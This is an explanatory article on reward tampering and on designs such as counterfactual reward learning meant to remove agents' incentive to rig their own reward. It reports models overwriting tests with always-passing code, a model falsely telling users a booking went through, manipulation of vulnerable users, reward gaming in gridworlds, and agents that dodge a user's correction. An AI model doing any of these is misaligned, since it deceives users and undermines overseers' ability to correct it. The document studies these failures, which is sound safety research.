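# Counterfactual reward learning and current-reward-function optimization

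## Why would an agent that learns its reward try to influence the learning?

Counterfactual reward learning and current-reward-function optimization are two ways to design reinforcement-learning agents that gain nothing by changing their own goals to easier ones. Both address a problem that arises when an agent's actions can change the reward it pursues.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns largely by trial and error to collect a numerical score. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the state changes, usually with some element of chance. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each situation. A *reward function* gives a number to each state or, in some treatments, to a whole history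 of actions and observations. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, meaning the sum of the rewards over all time steps, averaged over possible outcomes according to their probabilities. A cleaning robot might earn 1 for every time step in which the floor is clean.

Writing a reward function by hand is difficult. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compare it to designing the scoring function for a game. Designers usually start with a simple stand-in for what they want, see the agent score well through some easy behaviour they didn't intend, add requirements, and try again. Many researchers therefore have the agent learn the reward function from people, for example from their demonstrations or from their choices between two samples of behaviour.

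Learning the reward function and maximizing it usually happen at separate stages. In *online* reward learning they happen together: the agent acts on its present version of the reward function while feedback from people keeps revising it. The attraction is that people can correct a bad reward function when they see the agent exploiting it. But the feedback is now a target of the agent's optimization too, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. Suppose one answer from a person would install a reward function that is easy to satisfy, and another answer would install a hard one. An agent that can influence the answer collects more by getting the first. (A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can shift its expected outcome in this way.)

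### The standard objective

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make the problem precise by adding one variable to the usual formalism. Write $S_t$ for the state at time $t$, and $\Theta_t$ for the parameters of the reward function that the system runs at time $t$, the *implemented* reward function. The reward at time $t$ is then $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, and a standard agent maximizes the expected value of

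$$\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

$\Theta_*$ denotes the *intended* reward function, which would encourage the task the users want done. The next implemented function, $\Theta_{t+1}$, can depend on the present one, the intended one, the state and the agent's action. The dependence on $\Theta_*$ allows users to correct the reward function, but the dependence on the action means the agent can influence it too.

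An agent can raise this sum by changing $S_t$, which means doing the task: the robot cleans the floor, and the clean floor scores well. It can also raise the sum by changing $\Theta_t$ so that the same dirty floor scores better than before. The formula does not distinguish between these two methods, so an agent that plans well weighs a change in the scoring like any other consequence of its actions.

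Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the same objective under the name "real-time reward", with $\Theta_t$ standing for a person's state of mind. In their example, a user named Bob at first rates seeing conspiracy content at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same content at +100. Over three steps, a system that shows it every time collects −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the optimal policy is to show Bob conspiracies at every step, even though Bob as he began would have wanted none of them. The exact numbers matter little as long as the later gains outweigh the first loss. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time implicitly pursue an objective of this form, because each click reflects the user's tastes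 at the moment of clicking.

An agent may try to influence how it learns its reward function even if it has no special interest in that function. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms give agents an incentive to tamper with their reward, according to *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a DeepMind blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter. If a system learns from a step-by-step reward signal, and its trained model can predict how tampering changes that signal, it can learn that tampering increases its reward.

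### Tampering with the function, tampering with its input, and gaming

There are several ways to collect reward without doing the task, and they need different remedies.

Everitt and colleagues define *reward-function tampering* as inappropriate influence on the implemented reward function. Designers expect this function to come to match the intended one if certain conditions hold, typically that the agent doesn't change the function's code or interfere with the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers when it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions.

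*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) reports reward tampering by two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Wu and Tang trained the models on programming problems, with a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and a further 3 for passing every test. They also gave the models write access to the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested using it. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first training steps, but failed because their own solutions could not pass the new tests. They went back to solving the problems for a while, then from about the 25th step began replacing the tests with print statements that always passed. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini stuck to honest solutions, which fits the idea that models tamper when the task itself yields too little reward. Wu and Tang describe the set-up as a stress test and do not claim that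 working coding systems normally come with such access.

An agent can also influence its learning by interfering with the feedback it receives. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users tended to rate it badly when it admitted the error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In a therapy setting, only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, and the model learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful wishes while behaving properly with the rest. The experiments show that a model can learn to find such users through training, but provide little evidence of how common they are, because other language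 models played the users.

*Reward-input tampering* leaves the reward function unchanged but feeds it inaccurate information about the world. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it no longer has a reason to drive. Something similar may already happen in toy settings. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into simple text-based grid environments and recorded both the reward the model observed and a hidden score for safe performance. In a tomato-watering task, GPT-5-mini observed a reward of 13.26 but had a hidden score of 3.41, a gap that Çağatan and Zhao call consistent with exploiting the observation channel. Input tampering needs its own fixes, such as basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world.

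*Gaming* requires no tampering. The reward function is intact and its information is accurate, but its designers specified it badly. In the Boat Race environment, which Çağatan and Zhao also tested, the agent should travel round a circuit of arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini instead stepped back and forth between two cells, collecting the reward from one arrow tile each time. It scored 12.66 on the hidden measure, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, scored 48.42. Some of these failures may come from ignorance of the goal, which the prompts did not state. When Çağatan and Zhao told a different model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the best score.

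The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat input tampering as a kind of gaming, since the reward function fails to detect the false information. Whether something counts as reward-function tampering also depends on which part of the world one regards as the reward function. For example, the lie about the booking corrupts the reward function's input if the user's rating is the reward function, but it corrupts the feedback if the rating is training data for a reward function. The physical events are the same in both cases, and a model that contains only states, actions and rewards cannot distinguish them. Designers have to say what they regard as the reward function and which conditions they are relying on.

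Counterfactual reward learning and current-reward-function optimization deal with the problem of an agent influencing its reward function. An agent built on either design can still exploit flaws in that function.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Much of the argument about these designs uses graphs called *causal influence diagrams*. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are rewards (or "utilities"), and circles are chance events (everything else). A solid arrow means that one thing can causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

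The diagrams help to find *instrumental goals*, things an agent has reason to bring about because they lead to more reward. An instrumental goal must be both useful and possible to influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer may have reason to influence attendance. The lecturer would also benefit from controlling student illness, which affects attendance, but no arrow leads from the decision to illness, so controlling it cannot be a reason for deciding either way.

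This gives the first rule. An agent can have an instrumental goal to affect a thing only if that thing lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its reward, following the arrows forwards all the way. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved a precise version for diagrams with a single decision: the diagram *admits* an incentive to control a thing if and only if such a path runs through it. (The choice of a whole policy can count as a single decision, so the result covers more than one-shot problems.)

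The second rule comes from the word "admits". An arrow from X to Y means that Y can depend on X, though in a particular case it may not. A path therefore shows only that the incentive would exist for some choice of numbers, which may not be the actual one. A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists. It also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and a conclusion drawn from a missing arrow is unsupported if the arrow was left out by mistake.

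Now apply this to an agent with a changeable reward function. One path runs from its first action to the next state and on to the next reward:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2.$$

This is the path its designers want it to use. Another path runs through the reward function:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

Because the second path exists, the diagram cannot rule out an instrumental goal to tamper, but whether the agent has one depends on the case. For example, if the implemented reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, tampering cannot increase the reward. Proving that the agent has such a goal requires a concrete environment with numerical values.

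### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues supply one for their analysis of reward tampering, and it makes a convenient test case for every design that follows. It is a *gridworld*, a small board on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent pushes objects by walking into them, and a goal area lies in one corner. Two parameters set the reward at each time step:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

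The users want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended reward parameters are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. These values start out reversed, so the system rewards rocks. When the agent passes over the user's cell, both parameters change to their intended values, which represents a person correcting the agent. Each parameter also has its own cell, and stepping onto it flips that parameter between −1 and +1. The designers are relying on the agent not to walk around the user or visit the parameter cells.

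The map in the paper has one diamond and two rocks. Simple counting then gives the reward at each time step, once the agent has brought in whatever its current parameters favour:

| What happens to the parameters | Rock, diamond | Objects brought in | Reward the agent observes | Reward by the intended function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user corrects them | −1, +1 | the diamond | 1 | 1 |
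| The agent avoids the user | +1, −1 | both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| The agent makes both positive | +1, +1 | all three | 3 | −1 |

For an agent that maximizes observed reward, accepting the correction is the worst of the three options. Dodging the user yields twice as much reward, and rewriting the parameters yields three times as much, after a detour of a few steps. An optimal standard agent therefore sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both the rocks and the diamond. This policy correctly maximizes $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, the only objective the agent was given.

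One response is to isolate or encrypt the reward function to keep its parameters out of the agent's reach. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues do not expect this to keep working, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. They are interested in designs that remove the gain from tampering. Counterfactual reward learning scores what actually happens by the reward function that people would have taught if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. Current-reward-function optimization scores every plan by the reward function the agent holds now, so replacing that function later with one that gives higher rewards does not raise a plan's score.

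## What separates riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable reward learning?

An agent's actions can reveal what people want or help determine it. Armstrong and colleagues turned this difference into two mathematical conditions on a learning process, one stricter than the other, and worked out how badly an agent can behave when its learning process doesn't meet them.

### A learning process and its value

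Suppose the agent takes exactly $n$ actions and receives one observation after each. The full record, $h_n = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_n o_n$, is a *complete history*. In this treatment a reward function $R$ gives a single number to a complete history, the total for the whole episode. A reward-learning process $\rho$ is a rule that supplies the probabilities

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

A learning process gives the probability that $R$ is the right reward function, given everything the agent has done and seen. This definition is so permissive that it includes "adopt whatever reward function is on the notepad at the end", even if the agent controls what is written there.

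The agent also has to predict what will happen. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each next observation after any history and action. The agent may not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior $\xi$, which gives a probability to each candidate. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$V(\rho, \pi, \xi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

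It is an average over the histories the policy could produce. Each history's score is its average reward under all the reward functions, with each function weighted by the probability that the process gives it after that history. The history is therefore both what is scored and the evidence for which reward function should score it.

Because the scoring takes place at the end, the final reward function also applies to what the agent did earlier. Stuart Armstrong, the paper's lead author, gives an example in an older blog post, *Reward function learning the learning process*. A household robot can specialize in cooking or washing by pushing a lever. Its best policy is to cook two pizzas and then walk over to set the lever to cooking. The walk produces no food and only ensures that the robot is rewarded for the pizzas it has already cooked.

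Such an agent can look like any other reward maximizer. The inner sum in the formula assigns one number to each history, so it is itself a reward function, and the agent maximizes it. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from this combined function whether the learning process behind it was riggable. Their conditions therefore apply to the learning process, not the agent's behaviour.

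### Two conditions on the process

Start with the stricter condition. Suppose the right reward function depends only on which environment the agent is in, and let $\eta$ be the rule that links the two, so that $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$ is the probability that $R$ is right in environment $\mu$. The agent's actions do not appear in this rule. A learning process $\rho$ is *uninfluenceable* for the prior $\xi$ if some such rule reproduces it for every reward function and every complete history:

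$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The last factor is the agent's updated belief about which environment it is in. The equation therefore requires that a history change the agent's beliefs about the reward function only by changing its beliefs about the environment. The agent can gather more or less evidence, but it can't change the fact it is gathering evidence about.

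Everitt and colleagues represent that fact with the intended reward function, $\Theta_*$. Armstrong matches the two accounts in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* and points out that, to the agent, $\Theta_*$ is essentially another part of the unknown environment.

The weaker condition concerns averages. Write

$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$$

for the expected reward function after a complete history. Averaging reward functions just means averaging their scores, so an even mix of two functions gives each history the midpoint of its two scores. The process is *unriggable* for $\xi$ if

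$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, starting from any partial history $h_m$. In words, wherever the agent has got to, its plans for the remaining steps make no difference to the reward function it should expect, on average, to end up with. If some choice of policy does make a difference, the process is riggable.

Armstrong's summary of the paper, *Learning and manipulating learning*, connects this to conservation of expected evidence, the principle in probability theory that the average of the beliefs you might hold after looking must equal the belief you hold now. Suppose a tossed coin determines the agent's reward function. If the agent looks, it has an even chance of becoming certain of either function. If it doesn't look, it stays undecided between them. The average is the same in both cases, so the process is unriggable. But if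 the agent can also turn the coin over, it can make heads certain. That changes the average, so the process is riggable, even though "start at 50-50 and update on the last observation" still describes it.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If we average the equation for an uninfluenceable process over the histories that a policy would produce, the result doesn't depend on the policy, because the agent's average future belief about its environment equals its present belief whichever policy it follows. But not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable, as a very small example shows.

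### One question for two parents

Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child deciding between two careers. The reward function $R_B$ rewards becoming a banker, and $R_D$ rewards becoming a doctor. The child takes a single action, asking either its mother or its father, and that parent's answer determines which reward function it adopts. Banking yields reward more easily, so $R_B$ gives 10 to every history and $R_D$ gives 1. The four possible environments are $\mu_{BB}$, $\mu_{BD}$, $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$, labelled by the mother's answer and then the father's.

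The learning process stays the same throughout. Only the child's prior changes.

| The child's prior | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | The process is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree: $\mu_{BB}$ or $\mu_{DD}$, ½ each | ½$R_B$ + ½$R_D$, value 5.5 | ½$R_B$ + ½$R_D$, value 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers: all four environments, ¼ each | ½$R_B$ + ½$R_D$, value 5.5 | ½$R_B$ + ½$R_D$, value 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
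| Certain disagreement: $\mu_{BD}$ | $R_B$, value 10 | $R_D$, value 1 | riggable |

If the parents always agree, the child's proper career is a fact about the world that either parent can report. The rule $\eta$ selects $R_B$ in $\mu_{BB}$ and $R_D$ in $\mu_{DD}$. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines its career by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks its mother.

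The case of independent answers looks just like agreement as far as the averages go. To show that it is nevertheless influenceable, suppose that some rule $\eta$ did reproduce the process. Let the child ask its mother and hear "banker". Two environments remain, $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$, equally likely, and the process gives $R_B$ probability 1. Therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2} P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BB}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}) = 1.$$

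Neither probability can exceed 1, so both must equal 1, and in particular $P(R_B \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}) = 1$. If the child instead asks its father and hears "doctor", $\mu_{DD}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ remain, and the same reasoning gives $P(R_D \mid \eta, \mu_{BD}) = 1$. These results contradict each other, so no such rule exists, and in $\mu_{BD}$, where the parents disagree, there is no right career until the child chooses which parent to ask.

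Changing what the agent can do may matter as much as changing its prior. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that is meant to grant access to users who give the right password. Designers can let the bot ask users to type in their passwords without making the process riggable. But if the bot can send any message, it maximizes its reward by telling every user the password and then letting them all in.

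### Losing at chess on purpose

With independent parents, the child gains nothing by preferring one to the other, but an unriggable process is not necessarily safe. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a chess example. A coin toss decides which side an agent plays. On heads, it plays White, and its reward is 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays Black, and its reward is 1 minus that reward. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

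Each reward function has probability ½ whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that swaps will play White with a reward for White's failure, or Black with a reward for White's victory. Losing a competitive game deliberately is much easier than winning it, so the agent swaps and then loses on purpose.

In a comment on Armstrong's comparison of the two formalisms, Ryan Carey guessed that reward learning is uninfluenceable if the agent's decision has no effect on the reward function in any individual case, and unriggable if the effect is zero on average. His guess fits the chess player, because the swap changes the reward function whichever way the coin lands, and the two changes cancel out.

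Agents can also exploit an influenceable process in less dramatic ways. Armstrong's older post describes a robot that can learn its task from an adult or from an infant who answers at random. The robot considers both answers equally likely from either source, which makes its learning process unriggable. It asks the infant, because the infant is nearer, and obeys the answer. An agent in a gridworld version of the parent example likewise asks the father because he is closer.

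This kind of unriggability is also easily lost. The parent example is unriggable whenever $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DB}$ are equally probable, even if the parents' answers aren't independent, because the mother says "banker" in $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ while the father says it in $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{DB}$. In a 2021 post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong points out that almost any further information will make these probabilities unequal. Suppose the child finds its mother's diary and learns that she will say "banker". Asking her now yields $R_B$ for certain, with a value of 10, while asking the father still gives even odds and a value of 5.5, so the child can rig the outcome by choosing whom to ask. If the parents always agreed, the diary would reveal the father's answer too, and asking either of them would still give the same result. Armstrong concludes that a process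 that stays unriggable when the agent gains extra information is uninfluenceable.

### When an unriggable process has an uninfluenceable twin

There is a partial converse that doesn't depend on stability. Theorem 4 of Armstrong and colleagues starts from any unriggable process $\rho$ with a prior $\xi$. It guarantees the existence of another process, $\rho'$, with a prior $\xi'$ over a possibly different set of environments, such that:

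- $\xi'$ makes the same predictions as $\xi$ about the next observation, after every history and action;
- $\rho'$ has the same expected reward function as $\rho$ after every complete history;
- $\rho'$ is uninfluenceable for $\xi'$.

The new set can always be the set of all deterministic environments, where the history and the action determine the next observation.

This may seem to conflict with the proof that the independent parents are influenceable. It doesn't, because the theorem matches only the *expected* reward function and allows the rule $\eta'$ to select blends of the original functions. For the independent parents, this rule works:

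| Environment | Reward function selected by $\eta'$ | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\mu_{BB}$ | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ | 14.5 |
| $\mu_{BD}$ or $\mu_{DB}$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ | 5.5 |
| $\mu_{DD}$ | $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D - \tfrac{1}{2}R_B$ | −3.5 |

When the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in $\mu_{BB}$ or $\mu_{BD}$. The average of 14.5 and 5.5 is 10, the score that $R_B$ gives. When she says "doctor", the average of −3.5 and 5.5 is 1, the score that $R_D$ gives.

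Four environments are enough in that case, but they are too few if the parents write down their answers in advance and the child sees both notes after asking one parent. The child then knows exactly which environment it is in, so there is no uncertainty left to average over. In $\mu_{BD}$, the rule would have to select $R_B$ if the child had asked its mother and $R_D$ if it had asked its father.

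The proof solves this by adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. In one of them, the notes read "banker, doctor" if the child asks its mother and "banker, banker" if it asks its father. Each of the sixteen environments has probability 1/16. The child's predictions don't change, because the four pairs of notes remain equally likely whichever parent it asks. But each final history is now compatible with four environments, so $\eta'$ can again assign them reward functions that give the right average. In general, a larger set of environments helps because it gives $\eta'$ more values to adjust to match the fixed requirements of the histories.

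Armstrong's 2021 post illustrates this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child would hear "banker" and "doctor" with the same probabilities as before, but both parents' answers would now depend on a single hidden fact, the ghost's opinion.

The two processes have the same expected reward functions, and therefore the same values and optimal policies, so switching to the uninfluenceable one does not fix a badly behaved agent. The chess player still deliberately loses its game. Koen Holtman raised a related worry in a comment on Armstrong's summary of the paper. If people can see that an agent is able to influence its reward function, a prior that rules this out may contain very odd assumptions about the world, which could make the agent unsafe or merely inefficient. Holtman tried to build a toy example but did not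 find one that clarified the problem.

### Sacrificing reward under every reward function

Riggable processes can lead to behaviour that no candidate reward function would recommend. Take the child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function turns out to be right:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
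| --- | --- | --- |
| Score by $R_B$ | 9 | 10 |
| Score by $R_D$ | 0 | 1 |

In both rows, asking the father earns 1 more than asking the mother. But the child's choice also determines which row has the right reward function. Asking the mother makes $R_B$ right and earns 9, while asking the father makes $R_D$ right and earns 1, so an optimal child asks its mother.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if, from some history onwards, another policy is guaranteed to score higher under every reward function the process could select. Armstrong had described this behaviour in an earlier post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, which uses "biased" for riggable. Rohin Shah replied with a more concrete example. Suppose designers have ensured that asking a person whether they want heroin always scores higher than giving it to them without asking. If the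 agent gives the heroin, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns that giving is worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, the person refuses, and it learns that giving is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. The agent gives the heroin without asking because that earns it 5, while asking earns it 1.

The words "with certainty" matter because a sensible policy can score worse *on average* under every reward function. Suppose that two functions are equally likely to be right, and that a policy first finds out which one is right, then raises its score by 1 while lowering the other's by 2. Each function's score falls by half a point on average, compared with doing nothing, yet the agent always gains 1 under the right function. Armstrong's earlier post makes this point, and the definition of sacrifice doesn't cover such policies.

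Proposition 6 of the paper shows that an optimal policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty, meaning that no other policy does better under every reward function. All policies lead to the same reward function on average, so an agent cannot make up for worse outcomes by learning a reward function that gives higher scores. If another policy did better under every function, it would therefore have a higher value, and the original policy would not be optimal.

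Not every riggable process leads to sacrifice. Without the penalty, both parents score 10 under $R_B$ and 1 under $R_D$. The child still rigs its career by asking its mother, but it loses no reward under either function. By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling of its reward functions makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

A relabelling $\sigma$ replaces each reward function $R$ with $\sigma(R)$ and leaves the rest of the process unchanged, so $\sigma(R)$ gets the probability that $R$ had. It is affine if it preserves mixtures, so that a half-and-half blend of two reward functions becomes a half-and-half blend of their replacements. One example is the penalty for asking the mother, which subtracts 1 from the reward of every history that begins with that action.

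The proof shows how to construct a suitable relabelling for any riggable process. Riggability means that at some point two actions lead to different expected reward functions. The relabelled functions all score one action exactly 1 higher than the other, but the function that the worse action leads to is more generous across the board. Applied to the parents, the construction gives these numbers:

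| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score by the relabelled $R_B$ | 1 | 2 |
| Score by the relabelled $R_D$ | −1 | 0 |

The child earns 1 by asking its mother and 0 by asking its father, so it asks its mother and does worse by both standards. No relabelling can produce this result from an unriggable process, because an affine relabelling leaves the process unriggable, so Proposition 6 still applies.

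Theorem 7 is therefore about the structure of the learning process and does not specify the actual scores. Whether a particular riggable agent will sacrifice reward depends on those scores, which designers may not know in advance if they are relying on the agent to learn them.

### Learning the wrong fact

An uninfluenceable process can still be a bad one. Armstrong points out in an older post that a process that always returns the same reward function, and so never learns anything, is uninfluenceable. So is "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite". "Ask the infant" is also uninfluenceable, as long as the robot cannot change the infant's answer.

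Holtman's main objection to the paper is that, under the condition as it stands, a powerful optimizer may still treat the human teacher's state of mind as a means to reward. For example, a learning process might select the same reward function after every possible history, one that measures how much the teacher smiles. The agent cannot rig this process, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that induces smiling. Holtman argues that the condition needs further constraints, perhaps from a model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

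Most realistic proposals don't get far enough for this objection to apply, because anything that learns from human feedback is generally riggable. Armstrong acknowledges this but does not think it makes such proposals worthless. Designers might accept a little rigging in exchange for other advantages, and he recommends research into how to measure and limit it.

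## How does counterfactual reward learning work?

Counterfactual reward learning turns any reward-learning process, however easy to rig, into an uninfluenceable one. Armstrong and colleagues introduce it with an envelope that holds a written reward function. Designers could give a new agent any of these instructions:

- Maximize the reward function that somebody put in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximize the reward function that this envelope will contain in an hour.
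- Maximize the reward function that this envelope would have contained in an hour if we had not switched you on.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent properly obeys an instruction to use the reward function written on a note in an envelope. If the note was written an hour ago, the agent can only read it. If the instruction refers to the note that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write that note itself and choose whichever reward function is easiest to satisfy, so the process is highly riggable.

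The agent's score depends on the instruction people would have written without its interference, so the agent once again cannot influence that instruction. It can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that note about what people would have written. Forging a note may even harm the agent by destroying its best evidence.

### Running the default policy in every environment

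The general construction replaces "if we had not switched you on" with a default policy $\pi_0$, a fixed policy that the agent does not optimize. The designers also need a learning process $\rho$, which can be riggable to any degree, and a prior $\xi$ over environments.

1. Take one possible environment $\mu$ and work out which complete histories the default policy would produce there, and how probable each is.
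2. For each of those histories, look up the probabilities that $\rho$ gives to the reward functions, and average them:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

3. Do the same for every other environment. The result is a rule, $\eta_{\pi_0}$, that links each environment to a reward function, or to probabilities over several.
4. Let the agent act as it likes, and use what it observes only to work out which environment it is in:

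$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho_{\pi_0}) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The new process $\rho_{\pi_0}$ then supplies the reward function that scores the actual history.

The equation in step 4 has the form that defines an uninfluenceable process, which completes the proof. The agent's real actions do not appear in $\eta_{\pi_0}$, because step 2 averages over the histories of the default policy. They affect only the evidence in $P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$. This works even for the rule "adopt whatever reward function is on the notepad at the end". Each environment determines the probability that a given reward function would have been on the notepad under the default policy, and the agent cannot change that probability by writing on the real notepad.

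In the example of the child choosing between banking and medicine, if the default policy is to ask the mother, the rule selects $R_B$ in $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$, where she says "banker", and $R_D$ in the other two environments. A child who knows that it is in $\mu_{BD}$, where the parents disagree, therefore has the reward function $R_B$ whichever parent it asks. With the penalty of 1 for asking the mother, it gets a reward of 9 by asking her and 10 by asking the father. It therefore asks the father and no longer sacrifices reward to steer its own learning.

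The construction depends on how designers describe chance events. Suppose a person will toss a coin to choose the agent's task. If the prior contains one environment for heads and another for tails, watching the coin land tells the agent which task it has. But if the prior contains a single environment with a random coin in it, step 2 tosses the coin again and gives each task probability ½, so the agent remains uncertain even after seeing the result. Designers can avoid this by treating the toss as an unknown fact about the environment. Armstrong made this assumption in an early version of the idea, where all the randomness is in background variables that the agent's action cannot affect.

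### From a rewritten paper to a wristband

That early version appears in Armstrong's post *Simplified explanation of stratification*. People have written the agent's true utility function, either $u$ or $v$, on a piece of paper, and the agent will read the paper in an hour. Nothing stops it from overwriting the paper with whichever function is easier to maximize. Armstrong's remedy is to score each plan by the function the paper would have shown if the agent had done nothing. The agent scores the plan by $u$ in case that function is $u$ and by $v$ in case it is $v$, and weights the two scores by how probable the cases are.

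The post tests this on a trick in which the agent buys a lottery ticket and resolves to write $u$ on the paper if the ticket wins and $v$ if it loses. Some related methods evaluate $u$ by supposing that the paper ends up saying $u$. Under this plan, that would mean the ticket won, so the plan looks excellent. Armstrong's version instead supposes that the paper would have said $u$ without the agent. This has no connection with the lottery, so the ticket keeps its ordinary odds.

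By 2017 Armstrong had the general formula with a default policy. He wanted it to handle agents that are unriggable but still influenceable, such as a robot that expects its owner to choose between tidying and cooking with even odds. The robot could avoid the wait by flipping a coin now and adopting the result, which would leave the average reward function unchanged. If the default policy is "wait for the owner", the coin doesn't affect the robot's reward, because the reward depends on what the owner would have chosen if the robot had waited.

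*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a fuller example. A robot at a concert venue decides at the door who gets a wristband marked "18 and over", and later serves drinks at the bar. It gets a reward of 1 for serving somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without. It also loses 1 each time it asks for ID at the door. People recheck one attendee in a hundred, and if the robot made the wrong decision about a wristband, they correct it and deduct 1 from the robot's reward. Half the attendees are adults, and for two-thirds of attendees, appearance correctly shows whether they are 18 or over.

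The robot gives everybody a wristband. Refusing one to an attendee who looks too young has an expected reward of 0, while giving one leads to a sale worth 1 unless a recheck prevents it, so the expected reward is about 0.99. The wristband was meant to provide information about the customer's age, but the robot uses it to create customers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to make the reward for a drink depend on whether the attendee *would* have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. Under that default policy, adults get wristbands and teenagers don't, so the hypothetical wristband amounts to the attendee's real age. If the robot thinks the attendee is an adult with probability $p$, its expected reward for serving a drink is

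$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1.$$

A sale is worth ⅓ if the customer looks old enough and −⅓ if they don't. Handing out a real wristband no longer changes that value, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

The default policy in this example would perform poorly if the robot followed it. Checking every attendee's ID lowers the score by 1 each time, and the same action at the bar serves drinks at random, so the policy's expected score is −1. This doesn't matter much, because the robot never has to carry it out. Armstrong's post on stratification gives a more extreme example, in which the default policy is to take people apart to find out what they prefer. An agent that can foresee that the resulting preferences would condemn this leaves the people unharmed and tries to deduce their preferences instead. One of the method's drawbacks is that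 it still needs a default policy that would teach the agent something worth learning. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that the method is no use where people want real control over the agent, since the agent responds to what would have happened and not to what people actually do.

### Removing the bias by arithmetic

Armstrong and colleagues describe another way to repair a riggable process, which uses the default policy only for forecasting. At each point, forecast the expected reward function on the assumption that the agent follows the default policy from there on. When the agent takes an action $a$ after a history $h_m$, compute the correction

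$$T(h_m a) = e(h_m) - \sum_{o} P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\, e(h_m a o).$$

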